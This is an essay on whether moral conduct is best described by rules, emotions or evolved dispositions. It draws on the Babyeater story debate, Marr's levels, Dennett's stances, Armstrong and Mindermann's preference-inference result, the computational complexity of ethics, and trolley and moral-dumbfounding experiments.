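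The ship's psychologist suggests how this came about. The Babyeaters' ancestors took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and kept all their young in a common pen. Each parent gained by putting more children in the pen, but there was not enough food for them all, so the tribe raised more healthy adults if it culled some. Tribes treated parents who favoured their own children as traitors. The emotions that supported the eating later came to support honour, friendship and loyalty too.

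Readers of the story disagreed about how to describe this ethics. One thought that the aliens' main value was the sacrifice of the individual for the group, which is familiar enough among humans. Another replied that they value eating babies for its own sake. On this reading, they have the value because it benefited their ancestors' groups, but they do not think about that benefit when they reason about right and wrong. The psychologist gives a different kind of description, explaining the practice by group selection, in which groups with the practice did better than groups without it.

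If food became plentiful, Babyeaters who put the group first, and ate their young only to prevent a famine, would stop, while those who thought that eating babies was good in itself would carry on. We cannot infer from the history of group selection which they would do, because it could have left them with either value. That history does suggest that the practice might slowly die out over later generations, because tribes that ate their young would no longer have an advantage over tribes that fed them all, unless punishment of lenient parents kept it going. Meanwhile, living Babyeaters would act on the dispositions they had inherited, whether or not these still served their original function.

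The story includes a similar test. Once the Babyeaters had advanced technology, they could have altered themselves to prevent all births but one, and they chose not to. This suggests that they value the eating itself, but a species that put the group first might also keep the practice if it believed that the shared sacrifice held the group together. In some of the Babyeaters' own science fiction, wise old aliens explain that no species can learn to cooperate without eating babies, and that any species that did so would destroy itself in wars. Meeting a peaceful species that spares its children should give the Babyeaters second thoughts if they eat their young because they believe this, but not if they value the eating for its own sake.

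Another reader asked whether the species valued eating the children or only reducing their number. If they cared only about the number, they might accept contraception instead. They refuse to prevent the births, which counts against the idea that only the number matters to them, although they might also think it important that parents know and love the children they give up.

The Babyeaters' emotions matter for prediction too. In the comments on Peter Watts's *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, a post recommending the story, one reader argued that we can be sure only of the aliens' behaviour and that their inner states matter only for predicting it. Another objected that the Babyeaters feel intense sympathy for the children they eat. Sympathy is relevant even by the first reader's standard, because it leads us to expect that some parents will hide a child or go easy on one. If no Babyeater ever felt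 inclined to mercy, their tribes would have had little reason to punish it, which fits Kant's view that an imperative implies a being that might fail to follow it.

### Could the Babyeaters have evolved?

Commenting on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, Carl Shulman doubted that natural selection would produce such a species. He asked why parents did not keep their young in separate pens and feed them from their own share of the food. The tribes punished parents for favouring their own children, so parents must have been able to recognise them. Many real animals feed their own offspring selectively, and Shulman thought this a simpler adaptation than the elaborate instincts needed to enforce an impartial cull.

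He also argued that the common pen would be unstable. If all the young in it get equal food, an adult who brings more food helps everyone's offspring, while an adult who produces more young increases its own share of the survivors. Within the tribe, selection therefore favours adults who put all their spare energy into breeding and none into farming, and eventually the tribe has almost nothing to feed its young. To survive, a tribe would have to punish adults who brought too little food. Adults would then have less energy for producing surplus young, so there would be far fewer babies to eat.

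Shulman illustrated this with a tribe that puts 90 per cent of its effort into reproduction and 10 per cent into food. It produces 5,000 young, eats 4,970 of them and feeds the other 30. He then supposed that a gene variant, X, appears in the tribe and disposes its carriers to punish anyone who spends too little effort on food, and anyone who doesn't join in the punishing. As X spreads, the adults move effort from breeding to farming. More of each adult's offspring survive, and the tribe defeats its neighbours in the wars of extermination that the Babyeaters' ancestors fought.

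Shulman did not calculate the size of the advantage, but we can estimate it from his figures. Each percentage point of effort produces about 56 births (5,000 ÷ 90) or feeds 3 survivors (30 ÷ 10). If those rates stay the same, a tribe that puts 5 per cent of its effort into reproduction and 95 per cent into food will have about 280 young and enough food for all of them. It will raise about nine times as many adults as the original tribe without eating any babies.

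Yudkowsky replied that the Babyeaters would punish the newcomers. In a tribe that already ate its young impartially, a parent who fed only its own children would count as a traitor. A single carrier of X would condemn everyone else, and the others would cast it out. He also argued that X required more than one change, and that evolution often fails to make improvements that look simple to us.

The threat of punishment is a good answer to the suggestion that parents would start feeding their own young. It is less convincing against X, because carriers of X demand more food for the common pen, which Shulman said does not directly conflict with the instinct to eat babies. He also thought that one or two determined punishers could make a whole group comply through credible threats. The norm of eating babies must itself have started small and spread, so Yudkowsky could not make it too hard for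 a new norm to do the same.

In his other reply, Yudkowsky assumed that infants take little effort to produce, and that the adults eat them just before they start to grow quickly and need a lot of food. If most of the effort of raising a survivor comes after that point, a tribe saves very little by having fewer infants. Suppose we reverse Shulman's percentages, so that a tribe spends 90 per cent of its effort on food and 10 per cent on reproduction. Cutting out all the surplus births would then let it raise at most a ninth more young. Even this gain might disappear if, as Yudkowsky suggested, the cull removed children with weak immune systems or low intelligence. Shulman answered that the young were easy to see in the aliens' pictures, so they could not be so very small compared with the adults, or take so little effort to produce.

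Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of a tribe's effort goes into young that it later eats. A biologist could try to measure this in a real species, but Yudkowsky invented the Babyeaters and could choose whatever figure the story needed. He acknowledged that he had wanted baby-eating aliens and devised the evolutionary explanation afterwards. He claimed only that he should be able to "get away with it as fiction", and said that for real life he would have to rethink the matter from scratch.

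Shulman also conceded that punishment would be imperfect and that some eating of babies would remain, though on a smaller scale than in the story. He called the Babyeaters a "probabilistic surprise" rather than a contradiction. He suspected that many evolved civilisations would be at least as abhorrent as the Babyeaters, but he wanted an example based on something common among species on Earth.

Anyone can write a moral rule for an imaginary species in a sentence, such as "Eat most of your young." To defend that rule, Yudkowsky had to add assumptions about the resources infants require, the advantages of farming in large groups, the punishment of traitors, and wars of extermination. If these assumptions are compatible, the story is consistent, but it isn't evidence that any set of instincts that could evolve would produce the rule, because Yudkowsky chose every fact in the story.

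Darwin's example has a firmer basis, since hive-bees exist and the workers do kill their brothers. Instincts that produce this conduct can therefore evolve, at least in insects whose workers are closely related. But Darwin had to imagine a bee with a human intellect, and observing real bees cannot show whether such a bee would think the killing a sacred duty or, as Sidgwick expected, look for a milder solution.

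## Tests for which level of description is informative

When worker bees kill drones, we can describe their behavior by a rule or by their instincts. To decide which description is more informative, we can ask which one identifies the cause of the killing, or which one predicts more of the bees' behavior relative to the length of the description. These tests sometimes give different answers, and we cannot settle some questions about motives from conduct alone.

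### Levels and stances

The British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain anything that processes information, and Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applied them to morals. At the *computational* level, we state the problem the system solves, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. At the *algorithmic* level, we give the procedure for turning inputs into outputs. At the *implementation* level, we describe the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A shop till, for example, adds up prices by adding the digits column by column and carrying, and it does this with gears or circuits. A mechanical till and an electronic one may have the same description only at the computational level, because both add.

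"Return what is not yours" belongs at the computational level if it only describes which acts go with which situations. Guilt belongs at the algorithmic level, as a step between noticing that the owner has lost something and writing to him. Neurons belong at the implementation level. A rule that guides conduct also has a place at the algorithmic level. When the chess player puts her bishop back because she remembers the rule, her memory of it is a step in the procedure.

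Stenseke points out that moral theories blur these two levels, because "do only what your duties allow" both defines the problem and tells people how to solve it. A person's rules at the two levels can also differ. A driver may believe she ought to do whatever produces the most good, but stop at every red light because she thinks obeying traffic rules does more good than working out the consequences at each junction. Her moral rule could correctly be described as producing the most good, at the computational level, or as stopping at red lights, at the algorithmic level.

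Marr thought a system is easier to understand if we start from the problem it solves rather than its mechanism. This is good advice for a cash register, because we know its makers built it to add. It is harder to follow for guilt, which may help return property to its owners, maintain friendships or protect people from reproach. We may have to learn a good deal about when people feel guilty before we can say which of these different problems guilt solves.

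The American philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly distinguished three "stances", or ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

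We take the physical stance towards neurons. We take the intentional stance when we predict that the finder will return the wallet because she believes it is someone else's and wants to do what is right. We can take either the intentional or the design stance towards emotions. We take the intentional stance if we explain her guilt by her belief that the owner is worse off. We take the design stance if we treat guilt as a mechanism that normally makes people repair the harm they do, much as pain normally makes them protect an injury.

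A higher-level description saves work but stops working when its assumptions no longer hold. If someone heats a mercury thermometer to 500 °C, it no longer shows the temperature, and we have to think of it as glass and boiling metal to predict what it will do. Similarly, "she always returns what she finds" might predict a woman's behavior for decades but stop predicting it after a stroke. A neurologist who knew which part of her brain was damaged might then predict her behavior better than her oldest friend could.

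### Does the lowest level do all the causing?

Dennett's stances concern prediction. A reductionist may reply that we can predict a storm from a barometer, but the barometer does not cause the storm, and that the real causes of conduct are always at the lowest level. The Korean-American philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument for this, now called the exclusion argument. Applied to the wallet, it goes like this:

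1. Suppose that the finder's guilt causes her hand to type the email.
2. The movement of her hand is a physical event, and any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. In this case, the cause is some activity in her brain.
3. Events do not normally have two separate causes that are each sufficient. There are exceptions, such as two snipers shooting the same man at the same moment, but it would be strange if every human action were like that.
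4. So either her guilt is that activity in her brain, or it does not move her hand.

Kim concluded that anyone who thinks mental states have effects must be ready to reduce them to physical ones. This does not help us choose between rules and emotions, because the argument applies to both. If the finder represents the rule "return what is not yours", that representation has to move her hand, just as guilt does. And if her guilt is activity in her brain, it is still true that guilt made her write the email.

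The philosopher Ned Block worried that the argument proves too much. If brain activity leaves guilt with no causal role, then molecules may leave neurons with none, and particles may leave molecules with none. Kim answered that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack. A ten-kilogram table, for example, affects a scale in a way that none of its parts does. This answer allows neurons to have causal powers, but a defender of emotions will ask why guilt, which involves a great many neurons working together, cannot have them in the same way.

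Hilary Putnam argued in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) that the lowest level of description often gives a worse explanation even when it contains all the facts. He imagined a board with a square hole an inch wide and a round hole an inch across. A cubical peg slightly less than an inch high passes through the square hole but not the round one. Someone who knew the position of every particle in the board and the peg could in principle deduce this from the laws of physics. But the deduction would obscure the relevant facts, that the board and the peg are rigid and that the peg is too wide from corner to corner for the round hole. Unlike the deduction, an explanation based on those facts also covers pegs made of steel or bone.

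Kim could accept this as a point about explanation and still hold that the particles do all the causing. Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) extended the point to causes. Yablo imagined showing a scarlet triangle to a pigeon that pecks at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was scarlet, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one, and equally misleading to say that it pecked because the triangle was coloured, since it would have ignored a blue one. Yablo concluded that the best candidate for the cause is the one "proportional" to the effect, meaning that it includes what made the difference and leaves out what did not.

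James Woodward, an American philosopher of science, connected this idea with interventions. To find out whether guilt caused the email, we ask what would have happened if someone had changed the finder's state. Many slightly different patterns of neural activity would probably have amounted to the same guilt. If she would have written the email under any of them, and would not have written it without the guilt, then guilt is a better description of the cause than the exact pattern. But if a drug stopped people returning wallets while they felt as guilty as before about keeping them, we would have to look for a cause below the level of guilt, or one unrelated to it.

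We can compare rules and emotions in the same way. Suppose we tell the finder, truthfully, that the law of the country she is visiting gives lost property to whoever finds it. If she now keeps the wallet, though she is as prone to guilt as before, her beliefs about the rules made a difference. Suppose instead that a drug makes her less prone to guilt but doesn't change her beliefs. If she then keeps the wallet, guilt made a difference. Both changes might have an effect, and the first might work by reducing her guilt, because people who learn that something is permitted often stop feeling guilty about it.

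In the first case, we told her about an institution, which is at a higher level than the finder's psychology. Edge's *A New Science of Morality, Part 1* quotes a psychologist who favours reductionism "as long as it's paired with emergentism" and wants explanations of morality to go up to institutions and cultural traditions as well as down to the brain.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed measuring causation at each level by "effective information". We put a system into each of its possible states equally often, and measure how many bits its next state carries about the state we put it in (a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question). Suppose a brain has eight states. Seven are kinds of calm and lead at random to one another, and the eighth is guilt and always leads to more guilt. The effective information is 0.54 bits. If we group the seven calm states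 together and describe the brain only as calm or guilty, its present state determines the next one, and the figure rises to 1 bit. Hoel would say that the higher level has more causal power.

The main criticism of this measure is that trying each state "equally often" means different things at the two levels. We make the brain guilty one time in eight in the detailed description, but one time in two in the grouped description. If we also make it guilty half the time in the detailed description, and divide the other half equally among the seven calm states, the detailed figure is also 1 bit. So in this example the higher level loses nothing by leaving out the details, but its apparent advantage came from changing how often we tried each state.

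### Adaptations and goals

People who study evolution sometimes describe every organism as trying to leave as many descendants as it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this high-level description. He holds that individual organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers", a distinction he takes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

His main example is taste. Sugar and fat were scarce for our ancestors, so those who liked them left more descendants. In rich countries today, both are so plentiful that liking them does harm. If our tastes adjusted to maximize our number of descendants, people who ate too many cheeseburgers would start to find lettuce delicious. They don't, because human taste buds still respond to food as they did fifty thousand years ago, regardless of the effect today.

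One reader objected that we might as well call Deep Blue, the chess computer, an "instruction executor" and deny that it tries to reach good positions. The reader argued that organisms maximize their expected fitness by executing adaptations, just as Deep Blue reaches good positions by following instructions, and that Yudkowsky had confused the question of how with the question of why. This is close to the distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations.

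Another reader pointed out that Deep Blue calculates a score for the positions it might reach and chooses its moves accordingly, but people do not calculate how many descendants they will have, and many use contraception. The first reader replied that organisms maximize the fitness they expect, and that their expectations can be out of date. By that standard, even someone who decides never to have children is maximizing expected fitness, so we can no longer use the description to predict what anyone will do.

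The first reader was right that a system can both follow instructions and have a goal. But saying that something has a goal is useful only when it adjusts its behaviour to keep reaching that goal. Deep Blue does this even in positions nobody has played before, so "it is trying to checkmate you" predicts moves that no list of its past games contains. If the organisers changed the rules so that the checkmated player won, Deep Blue would still try to checkmate its opponent, and would lose. "It is trying to win" therefore has limits as a description of Deep Blue, but it holds in a much wider range of circumstances than "he is trying to have descendants" does as a description of a man eating a cheeseburger.

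We can also use this test on moral rules. Suppose the finder's email to the wallet's owner bounces. If her goal is to return the wallet, she will look for his telephone number or go to his address. If she only has a habit of writing to people whose things she finds, she may feel she has done her part and leave the wallet in a drawer. In both cases, her conduct fitted the rule "return what is not yours" until the email bounced.

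### Counting bits

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, suggested that a pattern is really present in some data if someone can transmit the data in fewer bits than it would take to list them one by one. He illustrated this with six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program made all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones and then adding different amounts of noise.

Listing every dot in one of these pictures takes 900 bits. We could instead send a short instruction to alternate ten black and ten white dots, followed by a list of the dots that depart from it. That list takes about 70 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, about 418 if 10 per cent are, and about 725 if 25 per cent are. In the noisiest picture, 50 per cent are wrong and the list takes about 895 bits. The instruction saves almost nothing there because the noise has destroyed the pattern the program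 started with.

Statisticians use the same idea to choose between models, under the name of minimum description length. The best model is the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = bits for the model + bits for its exceptions

If a model fails in *k* of *n* choices, there are C(*n*, *k*) ways in which the failures could have been distributed, and it takes log₂ C(*n*, *k*) bits to say which of them occurred. (This ignores the few bits needed to state *k*.)

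Suppose we want to describe a series of yes-or-no choices a woman makes, such as whether to return something. A moral rule takes 20 bits to state and is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. An account of her dispositions has to include what makes her feel guilty, how strongly, and how this changes when she is tired or in a hurry. It takes 120 bits and is wrong in 1 per cent of cases.

| Number of choices | Listing every choice | Rule plus exceptions | Dispositions plus exceptions |
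|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 46 bits | 127 bits |
| 500 | 500 bits | 160 bits | 158 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 302 bits | 198 bits |

Over 100 choices, the rule is a much better description than the account of her dispositions, which is worse than having no model because it is longer than a list of what she did. The two descriptions are about equally long at 500 choices, and by 1,000 the account of her dispositions is considerably shorter. Someone who deals with her once or twice a year is therefore better off using the rule, while someone married to her has reason to learn about her dispositions.

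These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify a real person's dispositions. The number also depends on the language used. If everyone already knows what a "soft-hearted" person is like, that one word may convey as much as a page of psychology. The long-run advantage of dispositions does not depend on the exact figures, though. A model needs to be specified only once, while the bits needed to list its exceptions grow with the number of choices, so the more accurate model eventually gives the shorter total description if it stays more accurate.

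The calculation also assumes that the exceptions are scattered at random. If the woman breaks the rule only when she has been drinking, adding "except when drunk" takes a few bits and removes most of the exceptions. The result looks like a rule with a clause, but it describes a disposition. We cannot use the compression test to distinguish the two, because it measures only length and accuracy.

The lost-wallet experiment shows that real conduct can be far from this example. Employees reported about half of the wallets with money in them. As a description of what each of them did, "employees return what is not theirs" is about as useful as Dennett's instruction is for his noisiest picture. The psychological account helps to explain why money raised the rate, but it is not much better at describing individual choices. Even for wallets without money, where the rate was 40 per cent, knowing the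 rate saves only about 3 per cent of the bits needed to list who reported a wallet and who did not. Both descriptions concern averages, and to compress the choices of individual employees, the experimenters would have had to know something about each of them.

Dennett did not think there is always one best description. In the same data, one person may see a simple pattern with a lot of noise and another a complicated pattern with less. If both predict well enough for their purposes, Dennett saw no further fact that would make one of them right. This conclusion is easier to accept for prediction than for causes. If we give the woman a drug that blocks guilt, a model of her dispositions may predict what will change, but the rule will not, even if it was the simpler description of everything she did before.

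### What conduct leaves open

The compression test can separate descriptions that make different predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered descriptions that make the same predictions. They studied machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their result applies to any observer.

They assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, which they call her policy, π. He assumes that a reward function and a planner together produce this policy. The reward function, R, gives the value she attaches to each act in each situation. The planner, *p*, which includes all her biases and mistakes, turns these values into conduct, so *p*(R) = π. The observer has to work out *p* and R from π.

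He cannot do it, because very different pairs produce the same policy. Three of them are particularly simple:

- She is perfectly rational, and in every situation she values doing exactly what she does. The reward function gives 1 to that act and 0 to any other.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. Her values are the reverse of these, and she always chooses the act that she values least.
- She has no goals at all, and her planner would produce the same conduct whatever she valued.

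Scientists normally choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The policy can be worked out from a planner and a reward function in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs above can also be made from the policy by adding a few lines of program, such as "give 1 to whatever she does". All three are therefore about as simple as a description of her can be.

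We can sensibly describe the finder as wanting the owner to have his wallet but sometimes being lazy or forgetful. This description has an equally troublesome counterpart, which reverses both her values and her planner. In that version, she wants the owner to lose his wallet but is so bad at getting what she wants that she usually returns it. The two reversals cancel out, so her conduct is the same under both descriptions, and the second is hardly any longer.

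Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is much more complex than the three simple ones, partly because it has to give the exact size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the description would have to specify why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that even the same person judges it differently on different occasions. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible description was a single symbol.

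We nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rational others are, and that people cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Researchers who fit models to human choices need similar assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison of their result to Hume's point about "is" and "ought" is rather loose, because what the finder wants is a fact about her, even if we cannot infer it from her conduct alone.

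If what she wants is a fact about her, we might learn more by looking inside her head. The theorem assumes an observer who knows everything she would do and say, but nothing about how her brain produces it. Suppose neuroscientists found activity in her brain that increased with the owner's loss, and she stopped returning wallets when they suppressed it. It would be perverse to insist that she had no goals, or that she wanted him to suffer. The neuroscientists would still be assuming that this activity counts as concern for the owner, but someone who observes only her conduct has to assume much more.

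*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) argues that any moral theory in a very large class can be represented by specifying which properties of the options matter in each context and how they matter. Two theories can differ in both respects and still permit exactly the same acts. Dietrich and List call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", where a theory's deontic content is its verdicts about what is permissible.

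Suppose one man thinks we should return lost property because the owner has a right to it. Another thinks rights are a fiction and we should return it because an unreturned wallet makes the world worse. We can adjust how bad the second man thinks an unreturned wallet is until he agrees with the first about every wallet either of them will ever find. Lists of what each man permits would then be the same, and so would lists of what each man does, if both live up to their beliefs.

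As with Quine's two grammars, we should look for differences in something other than the verdicts. The man who believes in rights may ask whether the owner has abandoned the wallet, while the other may ask whether the owner needs it. If they look for different information before giving the same answer, we have some evidence about which properties matter to each of them.

### Rules that nobody could follow exactly

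At Marr's computational level, we can state a problem without giving a procedure for solving it. Stenseke notes that anyone who claims a mind really solves the problem must accept that some procedure would work. For many moral rules, every known procedure would take far too long.

Stenseke uses a salad bar to explain why. If the taste of a salad depended only on how good each ingredient was, we could choose the best salad by tasting each ingredient once. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and horrible together. To be sure of finding the best salad, we would have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 combinations, and considering one per second would take about 34 years.

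The same arithmetic applies to doing good. Suppose a woman follows the rule "do whatever helps your village most", and there are thirty tasks she could take on. Mending the bridge is worth more if she also clears the road that leads to it, and painting the school is worth little if she is about to repair its roof. If any task can affect the value of any other, she has as many combinations to consider as the salad-maker. If the order also matters, she has even more possibilities to consider, since just twenty tasks can be done in more than two billion billion orders.

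Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. The number of combinations in the village doubles with each new task, so trying them all is not tractable. Some problems of this kind may have a tractable method, but most computer scientists believe that the hardest ones do not. In some cases, finding a solution guaranteed to be close to the best is just as hard.

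Rules about acts are often much easier to apply than rules about results. Stenseke cites a study by Lindner and colleagues that compared ways of checking whether a plan is permissible. If the rule concerns only the acts or the goal, the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the problem. For a utilitarian rule, the check belongs to a class of problems for which nobody has found a tractable method. This is one reason to expect people to use rules like "do not lie" even if their ultimate concern is the general good.

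But Stenseke adds that a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" is quick to follow only for someone who can already recognise X and knows that Y is right whenever X occurs. "Do not harm others" is short, but a teacher obeying it has to know about countless ways of harming a child. Ryle likewise argued that following rules requires judgment.

The Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", shows that a lack of knowledge can be a greater obstacle than a lack of time. If someone applies the rule using her own preferences, she only has to check each possible act against each preference, which takes 1,000 checks for twenty acts and fifty preferences. But on this interpretation, a judge who would not like to go to prison should never send anyone there. If she instead considers the preferences of everyone affected, a hundred people with fifty preferences each would require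 100,000 checks. This is still tractable, but she has to know what each person wants and how each act would affect them.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes how people with limited time and knowledge might simplify such problems. It starts with an ideal agent who considers every person or animal that matters and all the consequences of each act, however distant. A real agent has to limit *breadth*, the number of entities and influences she represents separately, or *depth*, the number of steps ahead she considers.

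Suppose a relief worker is distributing food to ten people, each of whom can affect all the others. There are ten entities and ninety influences, so the breadth, which is their sum, is 100. If she thinks of the people as two families, each of which affects itself and the other, there are two entities and four influences, and the breadth falls to 6. She can use the time this saves to plan further ahead, but she has to treat everyone in a family alike, so a sick child gets the same food as a healthy uncle. Kanwal and colleagues call the value lost by such shortcuts *moral regret*.

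On this account, two relief workers can have the same values and still disagree. One may give each of the ten people what they need today, while the other divides the food between the two families so that it lasts all winter. An observer who saw only their decisions might conclude that they follow different moral rules, although they differ only in how they simplify the problem. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that ethical theories are efficient strategies for different kinds of problem. Whether the theories arose this way is a historical question that the mathematics cannot resolve.

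Stenseke proposes that computational limits constrain human moral thinking, but warns that any consequences for our understanding of human morality "rest on speculative assumptions". Nobody knows whether the brain is a computer in any useful sense or, if it is, what kind. The results also mostly concern the worst case, and real problems may be easier. For example, a village in which each task affects only one or two others may be manageable.

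But if "do whatever helps your village most" is too hard to compute, a woman whose conduct roughly fits it must be doing something simpler. She may be moved by sympathy for people whose troubles she sees, which will often lead her to do what helps most. But it will also lead her to repair an old man's roof before she clears a blocked drain upstream that nobody has complained about, even if the drain will flood ten houses. We could predict this mistake from her sympathy, but not from the rule.

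## Experiments on moral judgement

Psychologists who study moral judgement often change one detail of a short story and see whether people judge the story differently. If they do, something about that detail matters to them, perhaps because they have a rule that mentions it, because it makes them feel something, or for some other reason. Much of the disagreement in this field is about which explanation is right.

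Many of the stories concern a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Either act saves five people and kills one, but far more people approve of diverting the trolley than of pushing the man.

### Principles that people cannot state

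People may judge by unconscious rules, much as they speak by rules of grammar they have never studied. *Universal moral grammar*, a 2007 article by the legal scholar John Mikhail, sets out a research programme based on concepts and models from Chomsky's linguistics. On this account, someone who reads about the footbridge case unconsciously works out who did what, what the act caused and what the person who did it intended, and then applies general principles to the result.

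The best known of these is the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits people to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The death on the side track is a side effect, because diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. Pushing the man saves them only because his body stops the trolley.

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put dilemmas of this sort to many people over the internet. The verdicts fitted the principle of double effect and varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion. We would expect this if everyone had the same moral grammar, but it may also be because people who volunteer for an online test have had rather similar upbringings.

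The two trolley stories differ in more than one way, since the man on the footbridge is also the only victim whom anyone touches. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, separated these differences. In their basic story, a man called Evan pulls a lever that drops someone off a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Each of three other stories changes one thing:

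- Jeff does not pull a lever that would have stopped the man from falling, so he lets the harm happen.
- Frank pushes the man with his own hands.
- Dennis pulls a lever to divert the boxcar onto a side track, and the lever also happens to drop the man in front of it, so his death is a side effect.

Cushman and colleagues used 18 such pairs of stories, six for each contrast. On their website, 332 people rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the expected direction. The experimenters then showed people pairs in which they had judged the two stories differently and asked them to justify the difference. They collected 526 usable answers and counted a justification as adequate if it mentioned a real difference between the stories that could account for the person's verdicts.

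| What made the harm worse | Average difference in rating | Adequate justification | Unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting, not just letting it happen | 0.9 | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Physical contact with the victim | 0.5 | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means, not a side effect | 0.5 | 32% | 22% | 17% |

Most people could therefore say they thought it worse to do harm than to allow it. Only about a third of the answers gave an adequate reason for treating means and side effects differently, although a quarter of the participants had studied some moral philosophy. Other participants said they must have clicked the wrong button, or they assumed facts that the story ruled out, such as that the man would not really be hurt. These explanations were about three times as common for means and side effects as for acts and omissions. Since the stories were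 very similar in form, Cushman and colleagues concluded that people had invented some of these explanations because they could not find the real reason.

The results for physical contact were different again. Many people could identify contact as the detail that had influenced them, but some then rejected it as a reason. One participant admitted being "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man, and now found that view hard to justify. If a person's rule is the one that best fits both her verdicts and her corrections, "do not kill by touching" is not this participant's rule, even though it fits the ratings. It looks more like a disposition that interferes with her rule. The distinction between means and side effects is harder to classify, because people who cannot identify it can neither endorse nor reject it.

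By Quine's standard, the distinction between acting and allowing might guide people, since they can state it, but the distinction between means and side effects could not. Even for acting and allowing, the evidence is not conclusive, because people may have worked out the principle only when the experimenters asked them to explain their judgements. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at showing that it took place. They also use "principle" for any factor that consistently changes verdicts, whatever the mechanism behind it, so they show that judgements *fit* the principle of double effect, not that an unconscious version of it guides them.

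It also does not fit everyone. In the pair of stories with the second-smallest difference between means and side effects, the average difference was 0.28 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people varied) of 1.77. With that much variation, the average could be so small only if some people had judged the side effect to be worse. A description of the average person's moral grammar may therefore be wrong about a particular person.

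Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that distinctions involving acts, means and contact affect our non-moral judgements about what someone caused and what he intended, and that we base our moral judgements on these. For example, people may think that Frank, who pushed the man, caused his death more fully than Jeff, who let him fall, and so blame Frank more. They would then need no special moral rules about acts, means and contact, and their only moral rule might be "do not harm people intentionally". This explanation predicts that the same distinctions will affect judgements of cause and intention even when nothing moral is at stake, which a purely moral rule would give no reason to expect.

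Supporters of the grammatical view often add that part of the grammar is innate. According to Cushman and Greene (2011), some of these patterns of judgement are already present in early childhood, which makes it unlikely that children get them from philosophy or law. But children could have learned them from their families by then. Evidence from infants would be more persuasive. In a famous experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, babies who could not yet talk preferred characters who helped others to characters who hindered them. However, Reinecke (2025), in *Are babies moral blank slates?*, describes a recent replication attempt that called this finding into question. Even if babies do prefer helpers, they could do so without having any principle about means and side effects.

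### Judging without reasons

Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work long dominated the psychology of moral development, assumed that people reach moral judgements by reasoning consciously from the principles they state. In their review, Cushman, Young and Greene distinguish two challenges to this assumption, one that judgement is quick and unconscious and the other that emotion drives it. They treat these as related, but someone could believe that people judge by the unconscious rules of a moral grammar without thinking that emotion has much to do with it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt accepted both challenges, arguing in 2001 that people usually judge by a flash of feeling and look for reasons afterwards.

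Haidt's best-known evidence comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a report of a small study that was never published in a journal. The researchers interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. In one of their stories, a brother and sister who are both at college decide to have sex once, on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. If a student said this was wrong, the interviewer argued back, pointing out that nobody had come to any harm. The share of students who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end. Many of the others ran out of arguments but kept their verdict, saying they could not explain it and just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*.

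Some of the students looked flustered, while others were, in the experimenters' phrase, "comfortably dumbfounded". In a magazine interview, Haidt told Sommers (2005) that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a page of university course notes, quotes a later finding of his that fits this view. People who had to keep something else in mind while the experimenter interviewed them became dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts did not change and they were no easier or harder to persuade. If they had reached their verdicts by careful reasoning, we would expect the distraction to affect those as well.

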